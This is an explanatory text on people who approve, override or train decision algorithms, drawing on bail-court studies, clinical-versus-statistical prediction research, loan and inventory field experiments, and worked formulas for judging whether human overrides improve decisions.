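# People as gatekeepers and trainers of decision algorithms

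## What gatekeepers and trainers do, and when a human check pays

Many organisations, including courts, lenders, hospitals and retailers, let an algorithm propose decisions and have a person approve them, overrule them or teach the algorithm to make better ones. The usual justification is that the person knows or notices things the algorithm misses. This is sometimes true, but the check is worthwhile only if the resulting improvements outweigh the cost of the person's time and the harm from good decisions the person spoils, which they may or may not do.

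Bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, are a simple case. Shortly after an arrest, a judge decides whether the arrestee can leave on a signature bond, which requires no money up front, or must deposit cash first. At some hearings the judge also sees the output of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a formula that uses age and criminal history to score three risks: that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime, or commit a new violent crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail, which the judge can accept or reject.

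Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial in Dane County that randomly assigned which hearings came with the PSA. When the judge saw the PSA's recommendation, he or she departed from it in 232 of 948 cases (about 24%), and was more lenient in 162 of those and harsher in 70. At hearings without the PSA, the judge's decisions differed from what the formula would have recommended about 30% of the time, so seeing the recommendation changed some decisions, but it did not make them detectably more accurate. The formula on its own would have done worse than the judge, in particular by requiring cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

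Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA*, guidance for courts that use the score, deliberately leaves judges free to depart from the suggested result case by case. It advises against rules that automatically tighten release terms for serious charges. It also tells courts to stop using formulas that recommend cash bail, as the Dane County formula did.

### The two roles

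The Dane County judge is a *gatekeeper*, a person who approves, vetoes or reviews an algorithm's output before it takes effect. An *override* is a gatekeeper's decision that differs from the algorithm's recommendation. A *trainer* is a person whose labels, ratings, demonstrations or corrections an algorithm learns from.

One form of gatekeeping requires a person to approve every case before anything happens. Bail hearings work this way. So does a robo-adviser that Bianchi and Brière studied in one of the 39 papers summarised in the *Management Science* article *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*. The software proposes trades when a portfolio drifts from its target, and the investor decides whether to make them. Bianchi and Brière compared this with fully automatic trading and found that requiring the investor's approval cost very little money.

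Under a veto, the algorithm's decision takes effect by default, but a person can stop it. For example, a payment goes through unless a fraud analyst holds it. If the person is too busy to act, every decision goes through, including the errors, whereas under approval every decision would wait. Under review of exceptions, or *deferral*, the algorithm settles ordinary cases and passes the rest to a person. How well this works depends heavily on the rule that picks which cases to pass.

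Some useful arrangements don't quite fit these forms. In a field experiment at a US chain of car-parts shops, Kesavan and colleagues let people adjust the forecasts going into the inventory algorithm instead of its output. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* reports that profits rose by 4.92% on average.

Trainers also work in different ways. Labelling means giving the right answer for an example, such as marking a scan as showing a tumour. Rating means scoring the algorithm's outputs or choosing the better of two, which is part of how companies train chatbots. Demonstration means doing the task so that the algorithm can learn to imitate it. Correction means fixing a faulty output, and the fixed version becomes a new example for the algorithm to learn from.

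A gatekeeper's mistake affects one case, while a trainer's consistent mistake affects every decision the algorithm makes afterwards. The same person can easily do both jobs. Any organisation that stores its reviewers' overrides and retrains the algorithm on them has turned its gatekeepers into trainers, whether or not it told them. Te'eni and colleagues built a system, Fusion, that combines the two jobs openly. People and a model classified messages from cybersecurity forums and gave each other feedback, and both improved over eight rounds.

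### Experts against formulas

Psychologists spent much of the twentieth century testing experts against formulas, and the experts usually did no better than the formulas. These results raise doubts about putting an expert in charge of a formula.

Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the earliest such test they knew of appeared in 1928. The sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 factors looked favourable or unfavourable for each of 3,000 Illinois parolees, without weighting the factors. Three prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizable fraction of cases undecided, whereas the count gave a prediction for every parolee.

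Having more information did not make the experts more accurate than a formula. In a 1943 study by Sarbin, college counsellors predicted first-year grades after interviewing each student and reading a thick file on them. An equation with two inputs, high school record and an aptitude score, did about as well for women and better for men. In 1941, Wittman compared psychiatrists with a 30-item scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale was right for 90% of the patients who went into remission, and the psychiatrists were right for 52%. Many of the scale's items were themselves psychiatrists' impressions, some of them very interpretive. So the clinicians may well have been seeing something real, and the formula was better at combining their impressions.

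The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such studies in a 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, and found the statistical method equal or superior in essentially all of them. By 1989, when Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed the research in *Science*, there were nearly 100 studies, with the same result in virtually every one. Grove and Meehl then reported a meta-analysis of 136 studies, covering medical diagnosis, job success, parole violation, bankruptcy and much else. They counted one side as better only if the gap was large enough to matter, roughly the gap between 50% and 60% correct. The formula was better in 64 studies, the experts were better in 8, and the two were about even in 64. In most of the studies, the experts had all the formula's information and more.

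The textbook chapter *Evidence for Strong Performance of AI/ML in Healthcare* reports that, in the full meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues, formulas were substantially better in 33–47% of studies and experts in 6–16%, depending on how the analysis is done. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find a field where clinicians could usefully specialise, but the 8 studies in which experts did better had nothing obvious in common.

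In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain why people who know more than a formula may predict no better. A formula predicts from recorded facts, $X$. A judge predicts from $X$, from unrecorded facts $U$ (such as a gang tattoo or an expression of remorse), and from noise $\varepsilon$, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. $U$ makes the judge's predictions more accurate, but $\varepsilon$ makes them less accurate, and so does applying $X$ less consistently than the formula does. In most of the older contests between people and formulas, the losses in accuracy were at least as large as the gains.

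### The broken leg

Meehl also supplied the best argument for letting people overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives Professor X a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and then you learn that the professor has just broken a leg. The right response is to disregard the 90%. Broken legs are rare enough that the formula's data may not contain one, so the formula has no term for them, but anyone can work out that a person who has just broken a leg probably won't go to the cinema.

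This is a clear case of *private information*, meaning facts relevant to the decision that the person has and the algorithm does not. The fact is beyond dispute, and its effect on the outcome is close to certain. Most of the grounds on which experts depart from formulas are much weaker, such as that the defendant seemed sorry or the candidate interviewed well.

If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, overriding a yes-or-no prediction helps only in cases where the formula is wrong more than half the time. If the formula is right 90% of the time, the expert has to pick out cases where its error rate is above 50%, five times its average. A broken leg is easily strong enough evidence of such a case, but a feeling about someone's demeanour probably isn't. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to override find too many exceptions, so they overturn more correct predictions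 than wrong ones.

Grove and Meehl rejected the common reply that the expert and the formula complement each other, so one should use both. When the two agree, using both changes nothing, and when they disagree, somebody has to decide which one to follow.

Still, the earlier comparisons of experts with formulas don't settle whether to have a gatekeeper, because the expert and the formula each predicted the same cases. Grove and Meehl left out comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict the hard ones. A gatekeeper can accept the formula's answer nearly every time and depart from it only for "broken legs", rare and decisive facts that the formula doesn't consider. Someone who predicts much worse than the formula across all cases might do that job well. In a study of bail judges that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, Angelova and colleagues found some judges who outperformed the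 algorithm's recommendations.

Conversely, an expert who matches the algorithm may add nothing to it. One meta-analysis in *Evidence for Strong Performance of AI/ML in Healthcare* compared image-reading algorithms with health professionals and found that the algorithms caught 87.0% of disease and the professionals 86.4%. The two could have such similar rates whether they miss the same patients or entirely different ones. A second look by the professional would recover nobody if they miss the same patients, but it could recover many if they miss different ones, provided someone can tell which of the two to believe.

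### The break-even sum

A check changes outcomes only through overrides. Wang and colleagues make this point about their field experiment on loan applications, another of the papers in the *Management Science* issue: if the human evaluators had never disagreed with the algorithm, the result would have been the same as using the algorithm alone. So the value of a check is the value of its good overrides, less the harm from its bad ones and the cost of all the looking:

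$$\text{gain} = N\,[\,e\,c\,L - (1-e)\,b\,K - r\,]$$

Here $N$ is the number of cases and $e$ is the share the algorithm gets wrong. The reviewer catches a share $c$ of those errors and blocks a share $b$ of the correct decisions. An error that gets through costs $L$, blocking a correct decision costs $K$, and each review costs $r$.

In this example, an algorithm decides 10,000 cases and gets 2% of them wrong. A human reviewer catches 60% of the errors and blocks 1% of the correct decisions. Each error that passes costs 50, each blocked correct decision costs 10, and each review costs 0.3.

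| | Working | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 200 × 60% = 120, at 50 each | +6,000 |
| Correct decisions blocked | 9,800 × 1% = 98, at 10 each | −980 |
| Reviews | 10,000, at 0.3 each | −3,000 |
| **Gain from the check** | | **+2,020** |

The check is worthwhile, but a less accurate reviewer can eliminate almost all of the gain. If the reviewer catches 40% of errors instead of 60%, the gain falls from 2,020 to 20. If the reviewer still catches 60% of errors but blocks 3% of correct decisions instead of 1%, the gain falls to 60. This second reviewer would look competent to a manager because they still approve 97% of the algorithm's correct decisions.

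How sure a reviewer needs to be also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Here, blocking a wrong decision saves 50 and blocking a correct one loses 10, so once the reviewer has looked at a case, blocking it is worthwhile if the chance that the algorithm is wrong exceeds one in six. The finding that clinicians' bad overrides outnumber their good ones would therefore be strong evidence against a check where the two mistakes are about equally bad, but not enough to reject a check like this one.

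The sum simplifies by assuming that catching an error undoes all of its harm and that all errors are equally bad. In a bail court the algorithm can be wrong in two directions, so Ben-Michael and colleagues assign separate losses to releasing someone who then offends and to demanding cash unnecessarily. Data can't determine how many unnecessary cash bails are as bad as one new crime, so somebody has to choose. If an organisation doesn't choose a ratio, its decisions will reflect whatever ratio its reviewers have in mind.

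This calculation leaves out some benefits of a human check. In a field experiment on investment advice, Yang and colleagues found that involving a human adviser didn't change the quality of the AI's advice but made customers more willing to follow it, especially for riskier investments, and the customers ended up better off. Reviewers' decisions may also be useful as training data, and sometimes the law requires a person to decide.

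The rest of setting up a gatekeeper or trainer involves estimating or changing these terms. Finding out what the person knows that the algorithm doesn't gives a first idea of $c$. Measuring overrides gives better estimates of $c$ and $b$, though this is hard when nobody learns how a blocked decision would have turned out. Who has the final say determines which catches and blocks take effect, and sending the reviewer only some cases reduces spending on reviews. Better review practice can raise $c$ or lower $b$. Good training lowers $e$, which makes the check less valuable because the reviewer has fewer errors to catch.

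## Finding where human judgement beats the algorithm

A reviewer can catch an algorithm's errors only if something distinguishes those cases and the reviewer can see it. Experience alone doesn't guarantee this, as the contests between experts and formulas showed. An organisation needs to find a *human advantage*, a gain in accuracy or value that a person's judgement brings over the algorithm's alone on a particular set of cases.

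### Where an advantage can come from

People most readily cite private information as the reason their judgement beats the algorithm. The sign of it is that someone can write down a fact, with its source, that is missing from the algorithm's inputs. Small-business lenders call such facts soft information, for example what a loan officer notices on a visit to a bakery. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a lender whose officers make the decision after seeing an AI model's recommendation. Officers added more to loan profits when they had collected and used more soft information, and less when they had agency problems, meaning that their own interests conflicted with the lender's.

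The slides for that study, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, give personal connections and pressure to hit targets as examples of such problems. They also suggest that soft information may be losing its value, because the lender's model uses 20,000 variables and some of them may capture the same information. This is only a hypothesis, but it is worth checking for any supposed advantage of human judgement. The officer knows that the bakery is busy, but the model may be able to infer this from its card payments.

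A person also has to receive the private information. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which contextual information that the AI lacked improved professional radiologists' performance, while AI predictions did not improve it on average. A hospital that shows its radiologists only the image and the AI's score loses this advantage.

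People can have useful private information and still make bad decisions with it. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises Flicker's experiments with a method called FIND, which asks managers for a forecast instead of an order, corrects the forecast for their biases, and calculates the order from it. Across eight experiments, FIND did better than both the managers' own orders and the algorithms Flicker compared it with. So people's private information is worth collecting, but that doesn't necessarily mean they should make the decision.

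A second possible source of human advantage is a shortage of past data. Algorithms learn from earlier cases and tend to be weak where there are few, as with a new product or a rare disease. Anyone with access to the data can check for this by counting the similar cases. People usually rely on an analogy instead, such as how the previous model's brake pads sold, so their advantage depends on how well the analogy fits.

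The environment may also have changed since the algorithm's data were collected. The signs are a later event, such as a new law or a factory closure, or a run of recent errors in the same direction. But people who know about a change can't necessarily predict its effects. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, cites a test by Liu and colleagues on cases unlike those the AI had learned from. On three difficult tasks, people working with the AI did no better than the AI alone.

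Sometimes the algorithm is sound but has received wrong inputs. A person can spot this when the algorithm's record of a case doesn't match what they can see, for example when the score is based on no earlier complaints but the file contains four. The person's advantage here should be temporary, because the organisation can repair the data feed.

Finally, the algorithm's target may leave out something the organisation cares about. A simple test is whether the person would still reject the recommendation if the prediction behind it were perfect. If so, the disagreement is about aims, and more data won't settle it.

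### Prediction and judgement

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb draw this distinction in their 2018 book *Prediction Machines*. Prediction means using the information one has to estimate what one doesn't know. Judgement, in their sense, means working out what the possible outcomes are worth. A decision needs both, because the best action $a$ is the one with the highest value of

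$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

where $p(s)$ is the chance of outcome $s$ and $u(a,s)$ is what that outcome is worth if one has taken action $a$. An algorithm can supply $p$, but somebody has to supply $u$.

Suppose a bank's algorithm gives a card payment a 20% chance of being fraudulent. Letting a fraudulent payment through costs the bank 100, and blocking an honest one costs 10 in lost goodwill. The expected cost is 20 for letting the payment through and 8 for blocking it, so the bank should block it. Now suppose the payment is a deposit for emergency treatment at a foreign hospital, and that wrongly blocking it would do harm worth 200. The chance of fraud is still 20%, but the expected cost of blocking rises to 160, so the bank should let the payment through.

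This example supports using human judgement, but it doesn't yet show that a gatekeeper is needed. If the bank wants to treat all hospital deposits this way, it can write a rule once and apply it to every payment. Likewise, a court system could decide once, for all its judges, how to weigh unnecessary cash bail against new crime. A person needs to look at each case only when the stakes vary in ways that nobody has managed to write down.

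The distinction also affects how to score overrides. If an analyst releases a payment because she thinks it is honest, and it proves fraudulent, she made a wrong prediction. If she releases it because the patient might die without it, the fraud doesn't show that she was wrong. Reviewers could later use the second kind of reason to excuse bad predictions, so it helps to have them record which kind they have when they override.

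### How people and AI do together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper tested for *complementarity*, which means that person and algorithm together do better than either does alone.

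On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The gap was 0.23 in Hedges' $g$, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than people alone by 0.64. These results can both be true because the AI was often the better of the two, and its help brought people only part of the way to its level.

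The average hides a large split. Where people were better alone, the combination beat both, with $g = 0.46$. Where the AI was better alone, the combination fell short of it, with $g = -0.54$. Two tasks from a single study show the pattern, with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time in both:

| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
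| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-AI combinations they studied, so the outcome depended heavily on that skill.

Arithmetic supports this explanation. If the errors of people and AI were independent, both would be wrong about birds 5% of the time (0.19 × 0.27), so somebody who always knew which of the two to believe would score 95%, close to the actual 90%. For hotel reviews the same calculation gives 88%, compared with 73% for the AI alone, but most of that gain would appear even if the person guessed at random. A review is either fake or genuine, so a coin toss is right half the time, and combining a coin with the AI in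 the same way gives 86%. The coin would be no help in practice, because nothing shows when it is right. For the same reason, the fact that a person is sometimes right when the algorithm is wrong is weak evidence of an advantage unless the person can tell when that is.

Later evidence supports the average more clearly than the split. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and code experiments on generative AI. By October 2026 it had collected 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35. Only 54 of the 451 experiments had measured the AI alone, so the second figure is based on a small part of the evidence.

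In those experiments, combinations beat people alone by a wide margin where the AI was stronger, but not where the person was. Complementarity requires beating the better of the two, which is the person in the second case. So the gain found in 2024 where people were better alone has not clearly reappeared with generative AI. These comparisons are exploratory and don't rule out a modest gain, but people being better than the AI now looks like a weaker reason to combine the two than it did in 2024.

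The averages may also understate what people could do with practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that only 10 had conditions in which participants were told the right answer after each case. Results tended to be better in those conditions ($g = 0.12$, against $-0.17$ without feedback), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. No study had directly compared feedback with no feedback, so other features of those experiments may explain the difference. Still, it seems plausible that people can't learn where they beat the algorithm if they never find out when they were wrong.

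### Shops, loans and child protection

Field studies can show in which cases people do better than the algorithm. The best example is the car-parts experiment, where adjusting the algorithm's forecasts raised profits by 4.92%. The web appendix to *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, breaks that gain down across 17,476 products and the 24 merchants who made the adjustments.

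The appendix includes a neat test of whether the merchants knew anything. Call the algorithm's forecast error $\varepsilon$ and the merchant's adjustment $\eta$. The variance of the error after the adjustment is

$$\mathrm{var}(\varepsilon+\eta)=\mathrm{var}(\varepsilon)+\mathrm{var}(\eta)+2\,\mathrm{cov}(\varepsilon,\eta)$$

An adjustment $\eta$ that is unrelated to the algorithm's error $\varepsilon$ only adds noise. To reduce the variance of the forecast error, adjustments must offset the algorithm's error enough that $\mathrm{cov}(\varepsilon,\eta)$ is below $-\tfrac12\mathrm{var}(\eta)$. The merchants' adjustments had a variance of 2,361 and a covariance with the error of −2,065. Since the covariance counts twice, the variance of the forecast error fell by 1,768 overall. The average adjustment was close to zero, so the merchants were using knowledge of particular products rather than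 simply correcting an algorithm that always forecast too high or too low.

The merchants' adjustments improved forecasts most for new products. For the 521 products in their growth stage, the average squared forecast error (scaled by the number of shops) fell from 5.98 with the algorithm alone to 2.35 with the adjustments. For established products, it barely changed, from 2.26 to 2.25. This pattern is consistent with the merchants having an advantage where past data is scarce.

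The profit gain from the merchants' adjustments was also concentrated in high-margin products. When Kesavan and colleagues ranked products by the gross margin they had earned the year before, the top tenth accounted for 66% of the net profit gain and the top fifth for 97%. In the bands between the 20th and 40th percentiles, the adjustments lost money. Yet merchants changed the forecasts for 79% of low-margin established products, almost as often as for high-margin ones (82%). An organisation therefore could not have told where its experts were useful by looking at how often they intervened.

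Supplier size also mattered, though its effect is harder to explain. Adjustments raised profits more on products from large suppliers, but they didn't improve the forecasts for those products detectably more.

An earlier experiment at a car-parts retailer had the opposite overall result. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) reports that managers' overrides of a decision tool reduced profits, but that merchants did better than the tool on growth-stage products and worse on mature and declining ones. The two experiments' results conflict on whether to give merchants discretion across the whole range but match on new products, so the finding on new products is more trustworthy than either experiment's average result.

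Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, had human evaluators work with an algorithm on loan applications, varying whether the evaluators had limited or rich information and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. The combination beat both people alone and the algorithm alone in all four conditions. Evaluators whose way of deciding differed more from the algorithm's disagreed with it more, but this did not make the combination any better. Noticing that the algorithm contradicted itself did help, for instance when the factors in its rationale didn't fit together. Such contradictions prompted evaluators to disagree with the algorithm when it was in fact wrong.

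In *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), an interview with ASU News, Lu said that the algorithm was already very accurate and that the gains came from a fairly small number of corrections. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. Showing evaluators the rationale hardly changed how often they disagreed, but it made them better at choosing when to disagree. The main benefit was fewer rejections of people who would have repaid, without significantly more bad loans.

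*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on car loans in which algorithmic underwriting earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriting and had 6.8% lower default rates. This is evidence against a general need for human underwriters. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, so the gap must have come from the riskier and more complex ones, which many managers would instinctively send to a person. The results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, who added people to an algorithm instead of comparing the two. A person who is worse at underwriting hard loans may still notice when an algorithm's reasons don't make sense.

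The clearest case of wrong inputs comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. To help them, an algorithm computes a risk score from county records. For a time, a technical fault miscalculated some of the inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), later recomputed the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

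The staff didn't know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and could look up the family's records, which apparently made some of the wrong scores look odd. The evidence is limited because the benchmark was the corrected score, not what later happened to the children. But it shows that people sometimes resisted faulty scores that a fully automated system would always have acted on.

### When the person and the algorithm share evidence

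In both the loan and child-protection studies, people had some way of checking the algorithm that didn't depend on its output. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, offer a model of why that matters. Imagine that someone wants to estimate a quantity, such as next month's demand, and that the world contains many equally informative clues about it. The person sees a set of clues $H$, the algorithm sees a set $A$, and each averages the clues in its set. The overlap is the share of the algorithm's clues that the person already has:

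$$\lambda=\frac{|A\cap H|}{|A|}$$

Precision, written $\tau$, is one divided by the variance of an estimate's error, so higher is better. If the person's estimate has precision $\tau_H$ and the algorithm's has $\tau_A$, the part of the algorithm's estimate that is new to the person has precision

$$\tilde\tau=\frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{1/\tau_A-\lambda^2/\tau_H}$$

A person who combined the two estimates perfectly would reach a precision of $\tau_H+\tilde\tau$, ignoring prior knowledge. If each estimate has a precision of 10 alone, the combined precision is 20 when they share no clues, 13.3 when they share half, and 11.1 when they share 80%, which is hardly better than either alone. The more of the algorithm's evidence the person already has, the less combining the estimates improves precision.

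A second opinion can add a lot when it rests on separate evidence. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000, with a doctor and an AI that each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one has given an opinion, and it is positive, the patient has a 6.5% chance of being ill. If both flag the patient based on independent evidence, the chance is 83%. If both relied on the same shadow on the same X-ray, the second flag would add almost nothing.

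People tend to overlook the evidence they share with the algorithm, so they treat its agreement as independent confirmation and count that evidence twice. In the model, this mistake can make the combination worse than the person alone or the algorithm alone. The table gives the results when the information everyone had at the start is as precise as the person's own.

| Overlap | The combination beats both alone if the algorithm's precision is |
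|---|---|
| 45% | up to about 1.55 times the person's |
| 67% | between 0.68 and 1.10 times the person's |
| 85% | (never) |

Above the upper limits, the algorithm does best by itself. With an overlap of 67%, the window is narrow, and an improving algorithm could pass through it quickly. If people combined the evidence perfectly, there would be no upper limit, so the double counting is the only reason in this model to remove the person.

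Amin and colleagues also argue that overlap stays roughly constant as an algorithm improves, provided it keeps drawing on the same kinds of data. A new source, such as a sensor or a feed of card payments, changes the overlap, so adding one should prompt a fresh look at what the person contributes.

The model assumes that people average their own clues without error, so a person who sees everything the algorithm sees, and more, could never do worse than the algorithm. But in the older contests with formulas, experts often did worse despite having all of the formula's information and more. Low overlap means that the person has something to add, but they may still add it badly. There is also no good way yet to measure $\lambda$ in a real job, though comparing the algorithm's inputs with what the person looks at gives a rough idea.

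### A checklist before creating the role

1. Write down what the person will know or notice that the algorithm doesn't, and where it comes from. "Experience" and "context" are too vague. "Has phoned the supplier this week" will do.
2. Go through the algorithm's inputs and look for the same fact or a close proxy for it.
3. Say which cases the advantage applies to and estimate how many there are. In the car-parts shops, most of the value was in a fifth of the products.
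4. Decide whether the person would be correcting a prediction or weighing up what the outcomes are worth. If the weights are the same in every case, set them once in the algorithm's decision rule.
5. Ask whether a cheaper fix would capture the advantage, such as repairing a data feed, adding an input or collecting the person's forecast.
6. Test the person and the algorithm separately on the same past cases, including the ones where the person is supposed to be better. Check whether the person can pick out the algorithm's errors before seeing the outcomes.
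7. Find out what else might influence the person's decisions, such as sales targets or personal ties to applicants.
8. Make sure that the person will actually receive the private information in time to use it, and will later learn how the cases turned out.
9. If nobody can complete the first item, don't create the role on grounds of accuracy. There may be other reasons for it, such as a legal requirement or customers' trust, and the organisation should then design and judge the role by those.

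## Measuring whether overrides improve decisions

A reviewer who has information the algorithm lacks may still use that information badly. So when people override an algorithm, someone has to check whether the decisions turn out better than they would have without the overrides.

The number of overrides is a poor measure of whether they improve decisions, as the car-parts shops showed. A reviewer who overrides often may be correcting a bad algorithm or worsening the decisions of a good one, and a reviewer who rarely overrides may be discerning or not paying attention.

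Asking reviewers whether their overrides improved decisions doesn't help much, because they see only some of their own mistakes. A judge who wrongly releases a defendant may find out when the defendant misses court, but a judge who wrongly detains one doesn't find out, because nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released.

### Selective labels

An organisation sees outcomes only for the cases it decided one way. A lender sees repayment records only for the people it lent to, and an employer sees job performance only for the people it hired. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem ("labels" is the machine-learning word for recorded outcomes).

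Outcomes after overrides don't reliably show whether the overrides improved decisions. When a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, there is no outcome to look at. When a judge releases someone whom the algorithm would have detained, there is an outcome, but it is easy to misread. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. Defendants whom the judges released against the algorithm's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or be rearrested than those whom they released in line with it. This gap does not by itself show poor judgement, because the algorithm had already rated the first group as riskier. A judge who predicts exactly as well as the algorithm but accepts more risk would produce the same kind of gap.

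A fair test therefore has to separate a judge's skill at prediction from their leniency, and estimate what the detained defendants would have done if released.

### Comparing a judge with the algorithm

The algorithm in this city scored each defendant's risk of missing court and of being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges saw the scores and the recommendation in a written report, which also contained facts the algorithm did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges and any concerns a pretrial officer had noted. Judges usually decided from this report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

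Angelova and colleagues' method begins with how the court assigned cases. Judges worked rotating shifts, so a defendant's judge depended on who was on duty. Among defendants arrested at about the same time, assignment was close to random. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, so lasting differences in results must come from the judges.

Next, they compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the comparison was with an algorithm that released the 80% with the lowest risk scores, whatever the official recommendations were. The measure is

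$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

where $M_j$ is the misconduct rate among the people judge $j$ released, and $M_{s(j)}$ is the rate there would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people. Misconduct means missing court or being arrested again. A judge who agrees with the algorithm about who is riskier than whom, and differs only in leniency, scores zero. A positive score means that the judge's overrides made decisions less accurate.

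The judge's own rate, $M_j$, is in the court's records. The algorithm's rate isn't, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained. Here is a simplified example with 1,000 defendants:

| | Released | Misconduct | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge** | 800 | 128 | **16%** |
| Algorithm: people the judge also released | 700 | 100 | |
| Algorithm: people the judge detained | 100 | 12 (estimated) | |
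| **Algorithm, total** | 800 | 112 | **14%** |

The estimate of 12 comes from a comparison with more lenient judges. The algorithm would release the 800 defendants with the lowest scores. This judge released 700 of them (87.5%), and 100 of those released (14.3%) missed court or were rearrested. If another judge released 95% of a similar group and had a misconduct rate of 14.1%, a straight line through these two points would reach 14.0% at a release rate of 100%. At that rate, about 112 of the 800 would have missed court or been rearrested if all had been released, including an estimated 12 of the 100 whom this judge jailed.

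Angelova and colleagues drew such lines through the data for all 62 judges, and repeated this at many score cut-offs so that every judge had a matching comparison.

In the example, the judge and the algorithm disagree about 200 people. The judge released 100 whom the algorithm would have detained, and 28 of them went on to misconduct. The judge detained the other 100, whom the algorithm would have released, and an estimated 12 of them would have gone on to misconduct. Whether the algorithm does better than the judge depends entirely on that estimate. If the true number were 28, the two would tie. Without data from lenient judges, the number could be anything from 0 to 100, and the algorithm's misconduct rate could be anything from 12.5% to 25%. In the real data, best-case and worst-case assumptions put the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm anywhere between 0% and 98%.

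The line is least reliable where it extends beyond what any judge did. This matters less here because many judges released nearly all the low-scoring defendants. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made best-case and worst-case assumptions about the remainder, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

### What the overrides did

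On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points at their existing release rates. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and about 10% did better.

Nearly 70% of judges would have seen less misconduct if they had released the same number of people at random. Random release would have produced a misconduct rate of about 14.7%, compared with an average of 15.9% among the people judges actually released. The 70% estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%.

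Releasing every defendant would have lowered the misconduct rate among those released but increased the number of people who committed misconduct. With 83% of defendants released, about 13 of every 100 people arrested committed misconduct, and about 15 would have if all had been released.

The algorithm that outperformed the judges was itself only slightly better than random release. When it released a little over 80% of defendants, the misconduct rate was 13.8%, less than a percentage point lower than under random release. Angelova and colleagues built a more sophisticated algorithm from the same inputs, which lowered the rate by another 0.4 points on average and outperformed 95% of the judges.

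These results can be reconciled with the Dane County trial, where the formula alone would have done worse than the judge, because the two studies made different comparisons. In Dane County the formula kept its own threshold for demanding cash bail and did worse because it was too strict. Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm to each judge's leniency and compared only the ranking of defendants. An organisation whose algorithm ranks cases well but is too strict can fix this by moving the threshold, without overrides.

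Differences in skill among judges also persisted over time, so they weren't just luck. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge whose estimated misconduct rate was one point above the algorithm's in the first half was, on average, 0.69 points above it in the second. The estimates for individual judges were still generally too noisy to show which of them were good, even though each had handled about 600 cases on average. A firm with five reviewers and a few hundred cases each can probably learn whether its overrides help overall, if the effect is large, but is unlikely to learn reliably which reviewer to trust.

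### What set the better judges apart

Because of that noise, Angelova and colleagues compared two groups. The lower-skill group contained judges with at least a 90% chance of being worse than the algorithm, and the higher-skill group contained everyone else. This definition of high skill is generous, since a judge with an 85% chance of being worse would qualify. Still, the higher-skill group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's on average, and the lower-skill group's was 3.5 points above it.

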